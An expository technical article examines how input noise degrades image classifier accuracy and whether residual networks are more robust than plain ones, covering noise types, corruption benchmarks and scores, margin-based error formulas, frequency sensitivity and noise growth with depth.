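# Neural network accuracy under input noise, and whether residual networks are more robust than plain ones

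## Input noise, plain and residual networks, and how robustness is scored

A neural network that classifies images, sounds or text makes more mistakes when random noise disturbs its input. For example, a network that correctly names an object in a sharp photograph may misidentify it in a grainy one taken in a dark room. Accuracy falls faster in some networks than in others as the noise grows, so two networks that are equally accurate on clean pictures can differ in accuracy on noisy ones. Part of the difference may come from how the layers are connected. Residual networks differ from plain ones in having skip connections, which carry values past a group of layers unchanged. Some theoretical work and a fair number of experiments address whether these connections make residual networks more robust to noise, and the answer depends on what "robust" means.

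An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in total. The first layer forms weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it, and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture, and the responses of one filter at all positions form a channel. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network classifies most of a large set of labelled examples correctly, after which the weights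 stay fixed. A network's depth is the number of layers that have weights.

### Plain and residual blocks

Deep networks repeat a small group of layers, a block, many times over. Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, write the plain block as

y = f(p(x))

and the residual block as

y = f(x + p(x)).

Here x is the block's input, p is a short stack of layers and f is the ReLU. The plain block replaces x with a new value, while the residual block adds a new value to x. The skip connection is the path that carries x to the addition, and the layers in p form the residual branch.

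If all the weights in p are zero, the plain block outputs zero and loses its input. The residual block outputs f(x), which equals x if x came out of an earlier ReLU and so has no negative entries. A plain block has to learn weights that pass x through unchanged.

That property is the reason for the design. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with adding layers to plain networks. A deeper network should have a training error no higher than a shallower one's, because the added layers could simply copy their input. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, a plain network of 56 layers had a higher training error than one of 20 layers. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem. Overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones, cannot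 explain it, because the deeper network did worse on the training examples themselves. Weights that would make the deeper network at least as good as the shallow one existed, but training did not find them.

Residual networks were designed to make it easy for layers to copy their input. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain and residual networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At each depth, the two networks had the same number of parameters. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error on held-out images from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered the residual network's error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

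It is not fully clear why deep plain networks degrade. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the common explanation that the gradients used in training shrink or blow up as they pass through many layers. He et al. thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause in their own plain networks, because they found that the gradients were a healthy size. Tripling the number of training steps did not remove the problem either. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but left the reason open.

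The degradation problem also makes robustness harder to test. At 18 layers, the plain and residual networks are about equally accurate on clean images, so a difference in accuracy under noise would reflect how they respond to noise. At 110 layers on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues report an error above 60% for the plain network and 6.43% for the best of five residual networks. A comparison under noise at that depth would mostly reflect the plain network's failure to learn the task.

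Yu and Tomasi proved that, for a simplified design with one convolutional layer per block, every residual network has a plain network that computes exactly the same function. Adding 1 to the weight that each filter gives the centre of its own channel makes the plain layer include the copy of its input that the skip connection supplied. The two kinds of network differ in where training starts and where it ends up. At least for these simplified networks, then, a claim that residual networks are more robust is about the weights that training tends to find, not what the architecture can express.

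It is not obvious whether skip connections should make a network more or less robust to noise. If noise n disturbs a block's input, a plain block passes it on only through p, which may damp or amplify it. In a residual block, the skip connection also carries the noise, preserving it as well as it preserves the signal, and the residual branch adds its own response to the noise.

Most of the networks in this literature, He and colleagues' plain ones included, also contain batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. It rescales a value x inside the network to

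x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + e)

and then outputs γx̂ + β, where e is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and training sets the scale γ and the shift β along with the other weights. A convolutional layer uses one mean and one variance per channel, taken over all positions in the picture. During training these come from the small batch of examples at hand. At test time the network uses stored values estimated from the training data, so that the answer for one picture does not depend on which others happen to be in the batch. Batch normalization is by then a fixed multiplication and a fixed shift. Noise can change the mean and variance of a channel, but the stored values remain those of the training data, and the rescaled channel no longer has the range that later layers met in training.

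### What counts as input noise

Input noise is a random disturbance of the data that a trained network receives. Studies of images mostly use three kinds. The formulas below assume pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and the descriptions of physical causes come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019).

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value:

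x′ = x + σε, with ε drawn from the standard normal distribution.

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of what is added. Such noise appears in pictures taken in low light.

Shot noise, or Poisson noise, comes from the fact that light arrives in discrete photons. A sensor that expects cx photons at some point will count a few more or a few less:

x′ = Poisson(cx) / c.

The mean of x′ is x and its variance is x/c, so the noise in bright areas is larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the signal. A small c corresponds to few photons, which makes the picture grainy.

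Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and replaces the rest with 0 or 1. Each value is replaced with probability q, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. Bit errors can cause this kind of noise.

How strong the noise is in a typical experiment can be read from the code of ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built. yamle, a software library, includes an adapted copy with these settings for full-sized images:

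| Noise | Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot | c | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse | q | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |

For a mid-grey value of 0.5, the shot noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09 at severity 1 and 0.41 at severity 5, close to the Gaussian settings. In all three cases, the code then clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Clipping makes the strongest Gaussian noise less Gaussian, because a white pixel, for example, can only get darker.

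The amount of noise at a given severity depends on the image size. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, such as those in CIFAR-10, the same code uses a σ of only 0.04 to 0.10, so the worst Gaussian noise there falls between the first and second steps of the scale for large images. The value of σ also depends on the scale of the inputs. A σ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255 in which image files store their values. Many networks also divide their inputs by the standard deviation of the pixels first. If that is 0.25, the same noise has a σ of 0.4 when it enters the network. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, avoids the problem, and speech researchers commonly state it in decibels. For an image whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25, Gaussian noise gives a ratio of roughly 10 decibels at severity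 1 and −4 decibels at severity 5, where the noise has more variance than the signal (both figures ignore the cut-off).

Noise can also enter a network somewhere other than its input, and results for one place do not apply to another. Label noise is wrong answers in the training data, which affect what a network learns. Weight noise disturbs the network's own parameters, for instance when an imprecise chip stores them, and such hardware can also add errors to the arithmetic. The "noise stability" in the title of Yu and Tomasi's paper refers to how much noise in a layer's weights changes the output, not to accuracy on noisy images. They found residual networks more stable in all but two layers of the simplified networks they examined, and they used this finding to explain why residual networks do better on new clean images.

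Adversarial perturbations differ from random noise because an attacker searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a particular network fail on it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both kinds of robustness using the error set, the set of all inputs that a network gets wrong. Robustness to noise is the probability that a randomly disturbed image falls outside this set, and adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies further than a chosen distance from the nearest point in the set.

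These two distances can differ greatly. A Gaussian disturbance of n values has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) at σ = 0.1. For a linear classifier that errs on 1% of such noisy copies of an image, Ford and colleagues calculate that the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23, less than a twentieth as far. Random noise is rarely aligned with the one direction in which the network is weak. A network can therefore withstand heavy noise and still fail under a change too small to see, although Ford and colleagues argue that the two kinds of robustness are linked and tend to improve together.

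### Benchmarks and scores

The most direct score is accuracy as a function of the noise level. Write F(x) for the class that the whole network picks for input x. Then

A(σ) = the probability that F(x + σε) is the correct class,

and A(0) is the clean accuracy. A plot of A against σ shows everything, including whether two networks change places somewhere along the way. One can also read the plot the other way round. For each image, Ford and colleagues look for the σ at which the network errs on 1% of noisy copies, which turns robustness into an amount of noise.

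Full curves are hard to compare across dozens of networks and kinds of damage, so ImageNet-C uses a few fixed test points instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied fifteen corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, at five severities each. Three are the noise types above, and the others are kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as low contrast or heavy compression. The benchmark is meant for networks trained on ordinary images, and anyone who trains on the corruptions should say so. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, with four extra corruptions meant for tuning. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) uses all nineteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions and treats the clean test set as severity 0.

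For one corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be a network's error rates at the five severities, and let A₁ to A₅ be those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

usually times 100. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise, 89.4% under shot noise, 92.3% under impulse noise and only 56.5% under a change of brightness. A corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise sounds like a comfortable improvement, and it means that the network is wrong about 71% of the time.

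The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all fifteen corruptions and the number that papers quote most. Only three of the fifteen are noise, so a network can improve its mCE by making fewer errors on blur and fog alone.

The mCE also rewards a network for being good on clean images. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error from every term:

relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)],

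where E₀ and A₀ are the clean errors of the network and of AlexNet. The average over the fifteen corruptions is the relative mCE, which tracks how far a network falls and not where it lands. By this measure they found little change between AlexNet and residual networks, although the plain mCE had improved steadily.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the relative score. First, it divides a network's rise in error by AlexNet's. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images by 45 points under Gaussian noise but by only 13 under a change of brightness, so one extra point of error from brightness adds about three and a half times as much to a network's score as one extra point from noise. Second, error cannot exceed 100%, so the error of a network that starts at 20% on clean images can rise by 80 points, while that of a network that starts at 40% can rise by only 60. If the noise is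 strong enough to reduce both to guessing, the network with the lower clean error gets the worse score because its error has risen further.

ImageNet-C images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so those with Gaussian noise also have some compression damage. Experimenters who add noise to an image in memory and feed it straight to the network avoid that damage, so their results are not quite comparable with ImageNet-C results.

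A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, ignores whether the answers are right and asks whether they stay the same. It consists of sequences of more than thirty frames, each sequence made from one image by one of ten mild perturbations. For noise, the first frame x₁ is the clean image and the rest are copies with a little noise. With m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

FP = (number of noisy frames xⱼ for which F(xⱼ) ≠ F(x₁)) / (m(n − 1)).

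For gradual changes such as a slow rotation, each frame is compared with the previous one. The flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's (23.65% for Gaussian noise), and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. The formula doesn't use labels, so a network that gave the same answer for every picture would score zero, the best possible score.

Effective robustness deals with clean accuracy in a different way. It comes from work on distribution shift, which means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use; input noise is one case. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plot many ordinary models by their accuracy on standard test data and on shifted data, and fit a trend β through the points. The effective robustness of a model is its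 distance above the trend:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is the standard accuracy and acc₂ the accuracy on shifted data. Their example is a model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, and Taori and colleagues would still call the first more robust. They add a warning: a change to a model can raise ρ while it lowers both accuracies, and nobody would want that.

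The score is reliable only if models follow the trend closely, and under noise they may not. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested well over a thousand models on many kinds of shift. For most shifts, clean accuracy closely predicted shifted accuracy. On the fog images of CIFAR-10-C, for example, a straight line on rescaled axes accounted for 99% of the variance. The most notable exception was Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, where models with similar clean accuracy had very different accuracy under noise. This leaves β poorly determined and ρ hard to interpret. On ImageNet-C, the trend under noise is closer to linear.

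### When the scores disagree

Suppose network A has an error of 20% on clean images and 50% under Gaussian noise, and network B has 30% and 52%. The noisy figures are averages over the five severities of ImageNet-C, so AlexNet's errors can serve as the baseline.

| Score | Network A | Network B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 20% | 30% | A |
| Error under noise | 50% | 52% | A |
| Corruption error | 56 | 59 | A |
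| Rise in error | 30 points | 22 points | B |
| Relative corruption error | 67 | 49 | B |

Network A is the better choice for a noisy camera because it is more accurate both with and without noise. But B loses less of its accuracy when noise is added, so it may be more informative for someone studying which design withstands noise better.

The remaining scores can't be calculated from these four numbers alone. On effective robustness, B scores higher if the trend β rises by more than 2 points between clean accuracies of 70% and 80%, and A scores higher if it rises by less. The flip probability can only be narrowed to a range. Noise must change A's answer on at least 30% of the images, because its accuracy falls by 30 points, and on at most 70%, because A classifies at least 30% correctly both with and without noise. For B the limits are 22% and 82%. The ranking at one noise level also may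 not hold at another. A's lead shrinks from 10 points without noise to 2 with it, and the curves might cross under stronger noise.

Residual and plain networks are likely to show this pattern. At 34 layers, He and colleagues' residual network is 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the plain one on clean images, so it could lose up to 3.5 points more under noise without having a higher error. "More robust" can therefore mean either a lower error under noise or a smaller loss from noise, and the following sections specify which of the two each result supports.

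## How noise changes a classifier's answer

Noise changes a classifier's answer when it moves the input across a decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores. The chance of this depends on the distance to the boundary and how much of the noise points towards it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact probability. The same formula also works well for deep networks, within limits.

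### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes, and let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. If the classifier is linear,

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight per input value, w·x is the sum of each weight times its input, and b is a constant. The classifier is right when g(x) is positive, and g(x) is then its margin m. Gaussian noise of level σ turns the difference into

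g(x + σε) = m + σ(w·ε).

The term w·ε is a weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers. It therefore follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Noise leaves the average of g where it was and spreads it out by σ‖w‖. An error occurs when σ(w·ε) falls below −m, so

error = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

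The distance r from the input to the boundary is m/‖w‖, and the error is Φ(−r/σ). Large scores alone do not make a classifier robust, because multiplying b and every weight by ten makes both the margin m and ‖w‖ ten times as large, which leaves r and the error unchanged.

For a point at distance 0.5 from the boundary, the error is Φ(−2) = 2.3% at σ = 0.25, Φ(−1) = 15.9% at σ = 0.5 and Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% at σ = 1. Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore multiplies the error by about seven, while doubling it again multiplies the error by only about two. As σ grows, the error approaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two classes.

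A misclassified input has a negative r, so noise can only raise its chance of being classified correctly. At r = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, the classifier gives the correct answer 15.9% of the time. Other disturbances also both cause and correct errors. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted the pictures they gave to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The shifts made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, a net loss of only 76 correct answers.

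### From single inputs to an accuracy curve

The accuracy curve A(σ) of a linear classifier is the average of Φ(r/σ) over all test inputs. An input's error is only about 0.1% when σ is a third of its distance from the decision boundary, and lower when σ is smaller. The curve is therefore nearly flat while σ is small compared with most distances. It falls fastest when σ is comparable to them, then flattens again as accuracy approaches chance.

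Classifiers with the same clean accuracy can have very different curves. Suppose that classifiers A and B are both always right without noise. For A, every input is at distance 0.5, while for B, half of the inputs are at 0.2 and half are at 2.

| Noise level σ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 100% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy of B | 98.9% | 89.4% | 82.8% | 77.8% |

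B does worse under weak noise because half of its inputs lie close to the boundary, and better under strong noise because the other half lie far from it. Similarly, a plain network could be more accurate than a residual one at one noise level and less accurate at another, even if the two were equally accurate on clean images.

In trained networks, the distances vary from image to image. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) examined the CIFAR-10 images on which noise changed a network's answer least often and most often. The stable images tended to be brightly coloured, with an object that stood out from its background. The unstable ones tended to have neutral colours and an object similar in colour to its surroundings. The paper's ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, was also considerably more stable on frogs than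 on airplanes.

### Margin and gradient in a deep network

A deep network is not linear, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like a linear function. Let g(x) again be the score of the correct class minus that of one competitor, and let ∇g(x) be its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to each input value. For small noise,

g(x + σε) ≈ g(x) + σ(∇g(x)·ε).

This is the linear formula with the gradient in place of w, so

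error ≈ Φ(−g(x) / (σ‖∇g(x)‖)).

The margin divided by the length of the gradient serves as the distance to the decision boundary. A network becomes more robust when this ratio increases. Skip connections may affect both the margin and the gradient, so knowing how noise grows from layer to layer is not enough to determine whether residual or plain networks are more robust.

With more than two classes, adding up the error for each competing class can count the same disturbance twice, because it may lift two wrong classes above the correct one. Han and colleagues solve this with a normal distribution that has one dimension per competing class and correlations determined by the angles between the gradients. Their formula gives the probability that a network keeps its original answer, right or wrong, and is exact for linear classifiers.

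They checked the formula on the ResNet-18 against a direct count over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. It was accurate when the noise level σ was low and became less accurate as σ grew. The network's confidence, a probability computed from its scores, was a worse guide. It depends on the differences between the scores but not on the gradient, and is the same for every σ.

The noise need not be Gaussian, because the sum ∇g(x)·ε runs over thousands of input values. By the central limit theorem, it is close to normal for most kinds of noise that disturb each value independently. This may be why networks that are robust to one kind of noise tend to be robust to others. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained three copies of ResNet-18, one each on Gaussian, impulse and speckle noise. Each copy kept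 at least 96% of its clean accuracy under all three. Impulse noise also reduces the picture's contrast, because replacing a share q of the values with 0 or 1 moves the average of every pixel towards mid-grey.

The approximation fails when the gradient changes over the distance that the noise covers. Including the curvature of g gives

g(x + σε) ≈ g(x) + σ(∇g(x)·ε) + ½σ²(εᵀHε),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The average of εᵀHε is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, one for each input value. These entries may all be tiny, but there are thousands of them. Curvature can therefore shift the average of g, which the gradient alone never does, and the shift grows with the square of σ. If it is negative, the network loses margin on nearly every noisy copy. (A network of ReLUs consists of flat pieces with no curvature inside them, but moving from one piece to the next has a similar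 effect.)

Han and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging g and its gradient over a few noisy copies of the image (five were enough) instead of computing both at the clean image. The averages include the shift, and this version followed the direct count more closely. It also stayed accurate up to higher noise levels in networks trained with a penalty on large gradients. Han and colleagues attribute this to such networks being closer to linear.

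### Why random noise must be so large

The smallest change that alters a linear classifier's answer points straight at the boundary and has length r. Most of a random change runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. In n dimensions, the squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√n perpendicular to the boundary. A random change therefore needs a length of about r√n to move the input by r towards the boundary. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388.

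This agrees with the formula for the error. Noise of level σ has a length of about σ√n but moves the input only about σ towards or away from the boundary. So errors become common once σ is close to r, when the noise has a length of about r√n.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) established this relation for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to curved boundaries and to a mixture of random and adversarial noise. In the mixed case, one picks k directions at random and then searches for the most harmful combination of them. The noise needed to change the classifier's answer has a length of about r√(n/k). If k is 1% of n, this is only 10r, so the noise can be mostly random and still too small to notice.

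For a single random direction (k = 1), the factor varies widely with the direction drawn. Half of all straight lines through the input meet a flat boundary within about 1.5r√n, but one in ten is so nearly parallel to the boundary that it doesn't reach it until 8r√n or farther.

Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues tested the relation on four plain networks: two small ones for digits and CIFAR-10 images, and two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19, for ImageNet. They divided the measured length by r√(n/k), which should give 1 if the relation holds. Over 1,000 images per network, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every k down to 1% of n.

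The evidence is weaker for purely random noise, where k, the number of random directions, is 1. The theorem requires the boundary to have a radius of curvature of at least 5rn/k, where r is the distance to the boundary and n is the number of input dimensions, and more when k is small. For an ImageNet picture and k = 1, that is over 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat, but the curvature estimated from them met the condition for k equal to 0.1% of n, which is about 150 directions rather than one.

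Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied random noise directly in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They assumed only that the decision boundary near the input lies between two parallel planes, and they reported that their predictions agreed well with measurements on deep networks.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

One can also use the linear formula in reverse, to turn an error rate into a distance. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image gets a wrong answer, the boundary lies at

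r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is how Ford and colleagues arrived at a distance of 0.23 for an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. To see whether deep networks follow the same rule, they compared each image's σ for 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based attack could find. In CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks alike, most images lay close to the line r = 2.33σ. The largest departure came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest errors were further away than the rule predicts.

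In one of their examples, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as miniature poodles at σ = 0.08. By the rule, the nearest such error should be 0.246 from the original picture, and a search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy is about 31 from the original. But a search for errors of any class found one at only 0.024, which the network classified as "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Either the network made this mistake very often under noise, or the region it classifies as "indri" is much smaller than the half-space that the rule assumes.

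Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. It limits the distance to the nearest error from noisy images, rather than from the clean one. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, at least half of all copies have an error within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For the median noisy copy to be at least 0.5 from the nearest error at σ = 0.1, the error rate must be no higher than Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. The five networks they tested were already close to the limit, so moving errors much farther from noisy images would require making fewer errors in noise.

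The link between adversarial robustness and robustness to noise has exceptions. Ford and colleagues mention a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training made more robust to small perturbations but not to noise, which they attribute to a decision boundary that is far from linear. Laugros and colleagues go further and conclude that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent. But Gaussian noise is only one of the ten perturbations in their benchmark. The others include rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, to which the argument about half-spaces does not apply, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

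The linear approximation works for networks with and without skip connections. The networks that Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues tested have none, and neither does Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues tested, but the ResNet-18 that Han and colleagues tested does. If both plain and residual networks have nearly flat decision boundaries, a difference in robustness probably comes from their margins and gradients rather than from the shape of the boundary. However, none of these experiments isolates the effect of skip connections.

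### Noise at different frequencies

So far, the noise has been white, meaning it disturbs every value independently and is equally strong in all directions. Franceschi and colleagues also allow correlated noise with covariance matrix Σ. The spread of the scores is then √(wᵀΣw) instead of σ‖w‖, so noise does more harm when it is concentrated in directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad (low spatial frequency) to fine (high spatial frequency). Broad patterns carry overall shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while fine ones carry texture and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, but white noise has the same amount at every frequency, so a noisy photograph has its worst signal-to-noise ratio in the fine detail.

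In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive networks are to each frequency. They added one striped pattern at a time to the test images, always with the same total strength and a random sign in each colour channel, and recorded the error. A Fourier heat map plots the error for every pattern, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

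A 28-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet were both highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, single-frequency patterns changed the pixels by a root mean square of at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of them cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to below 30%. Under white Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.08 to 0.38, the same network was still right 45% of the time. A weak disturbance at a single frequency can therefore reduce accuracy more than much stronger noise spread over all frequencies.

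Yin and colleagues think that networks are sensitive to fine detail because this detail helps them classify clean images. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures that kept only the high frequencies. People can hardly see anything in these pictures, but the networks classified more than 50% of them correctly. Training on ordinary images gives a network no reason to ignore this information.

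Removing the high frequencies before the image enters the network improves accuracy under noise only slightly. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues kept a 15 by 15 square of low frequencies out of 32 by 32. This removes about 78% of the power of white noise, which is equivalent to cutting σ by more than half. Accuracy under shot noise rose only from 68% to 74%, while clean accuracy fell from 96% to 92% and accuracy in fog from 90% to 82%. Without the fine detail, the network must rely more on coarse patterns, which the remaining noise disturbs. Training on Gaussian noise also shifts the network's sensitivity towards low frequencies, but it improves accuracy under noise much more than filtering does.

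Frequency alone does not explain how noise affects accuracy. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength as fog at each frequency, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, which make up most of the image.

Later studies found that sensitivity to frequency depends on the type of network and on the data. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) compares convolutional networks with transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The middle and high frequencies of adversarial perturbations caused the damage to convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies caused it to transformers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary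 transformer for ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its counterpart for CIFAR-10. Both results concern adversarial perturbations, so they may not hold for random noise, but they suggest that a heat map for small images may not describe a network for large ones.

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses Fourier heat maps to compare training methods. The method with the smallest average loss across frequencies on CIFAR-10 also did better on corrupted ImageNet images, but the paper does not establish whether the CIFAR-10 result explains the ImageNet result.

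Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) applied a test from human vision research to models that answer in words, in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They showed each model faint noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies, asked whether it could see a pattern, and raised the contrast until the answer was "yes" half the time. The eight open models compared with human vision differed widely in which frequencies they detected best. These differences helped predict how well the models handled frequency-filtered images, although the measured sensitivity also changed with the wording of the question.

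## How noise grows with depth in plain and residual networks

Input noise passes through every layer of a network before reaching the scores. Each layer may change the size of the noise relative to the image only slightly, but these changes can multiply over a hundred layers. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how fast noise grows in plain and residual networks with random weights, as they are before training. Skip connections slow the growth enormously in networks with batch normalization, but much less in ReLU networks without it.

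### Measuring noise against signal

Labatie follows a clean image and a small amount of noise through the network together. Let xₗ₋₁ be the values that enter layer l and dxₗ₋₁ the noise on them. The layer forms weighted sums, with weights W and constants b, and then applies the ReLU φ:

yₗ = Wxₗ₋₁ + b, with noise dyₗ = W dxₗ₋₁

xₗ = φ(yₗ), with noise dxₗ = φ′(yₗ) dyₗ.

A unit is one weighted sum followed by its ReLU. The ReLU's slope φ′ is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one, so each unit either passes its noise on or blocks it.

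The signal at a layer is whatever distinguishes one input from another. Labatie measures it as the variance of the layer's values across images and positions, averaged over channels, which leaves out anything that all images have in common. The strength of the noise is the variance of dx. The normalized sensitivity χ compares the noise-to-signal ratio at a layer with the ratio at the input, both in standard deviations:

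χ = √(noise variance / signal variance at layer l) ÷ √(noise variance / signal variance at the input).

In decibels, this becomes

signal-to-noise ratio at layer l = signal-to-noise ratio at the input − 20 log₁₀ χ.

A χ of 2 lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 decibels, and a χ of 10 lowers it by 20. A network that only multiplied its input by a constant would have a χ of 1, because signal and noise would scale by the same factor.

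χ can fall below 1, which means that the network has improved the ratio. In Labatie's example, a single input value clusters around −1 and 1 and passes through one layer with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards both ends. The data lie where the curve is fairly flat, so the layer shrinks the noise around each cluster more than the gap between the clusters.

At the last layer, χ is closely related to the ratio of margin to gradient that determines the error. Suppose that the last layer computes the difference g between the scores of two classes, and let s be the standard deviation of the input values. For an image with a typical gradient and a margin of one standard deviation of g, the formula for the error becomes

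error ≈ Φ(−s / (σχ)).

With s = 0.25 and σ = 0.08 (the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C), the error is 0.1% for χ = 1, 15% for χ = 3 and 38% for χ = 10.

### Plain networks without normalization

Labatie draws the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each sum, and sets the constants b to zero. This is a standard starting point for training ReLU networks. On average, it keeps the noise variance the same from layer to layer, because the weighted sums double the variance and the ReLU halves it by blocking the noise in about half the cases.

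The ReLU reduces the signal variance by a larger factor than the noise variance. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −2 for half of the images and 2 for the other half. The ReLU changes these values to 0 and 2, cutting their variance from 4 to 1. It only halves the noise variance, because the noise still passes through for every image with a positive sum. The noise variance therefore doubles relative to the signal variance, and χ grows by a factor of √2.

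The general formula for the factor by which one layer multiplies χ is

factor = 1 / √(1 − E[m⁺m⁻] / v).

Here v is the signal variance entering the layer, m⁺ is the average of y over images (counting negative values as zero), m⁻ is the same average for −y, and E is the average over units. If y follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the factor is 1.21, a loss of 1.7 decibels. The factor is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if no unit is positive for some images and negative for others. So χ never falls with depth, apart from random fluctuations, which are small in wide layers.

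Labatie shows that this leaves two possibilities, both bad. If χ grows exponentially, the signal shrinks towards a point, so the differences between images become negligible next to what the images have in common. Otherwise, the factor by which χ grows per layer approaches 1, and nearly every unit must be positive for all images or negative for all images. This happens when the images lie almost on one ray from the origin, because with b at zero, each unit divides the space along a plane through the origin, which leaves the whole ray on one side.

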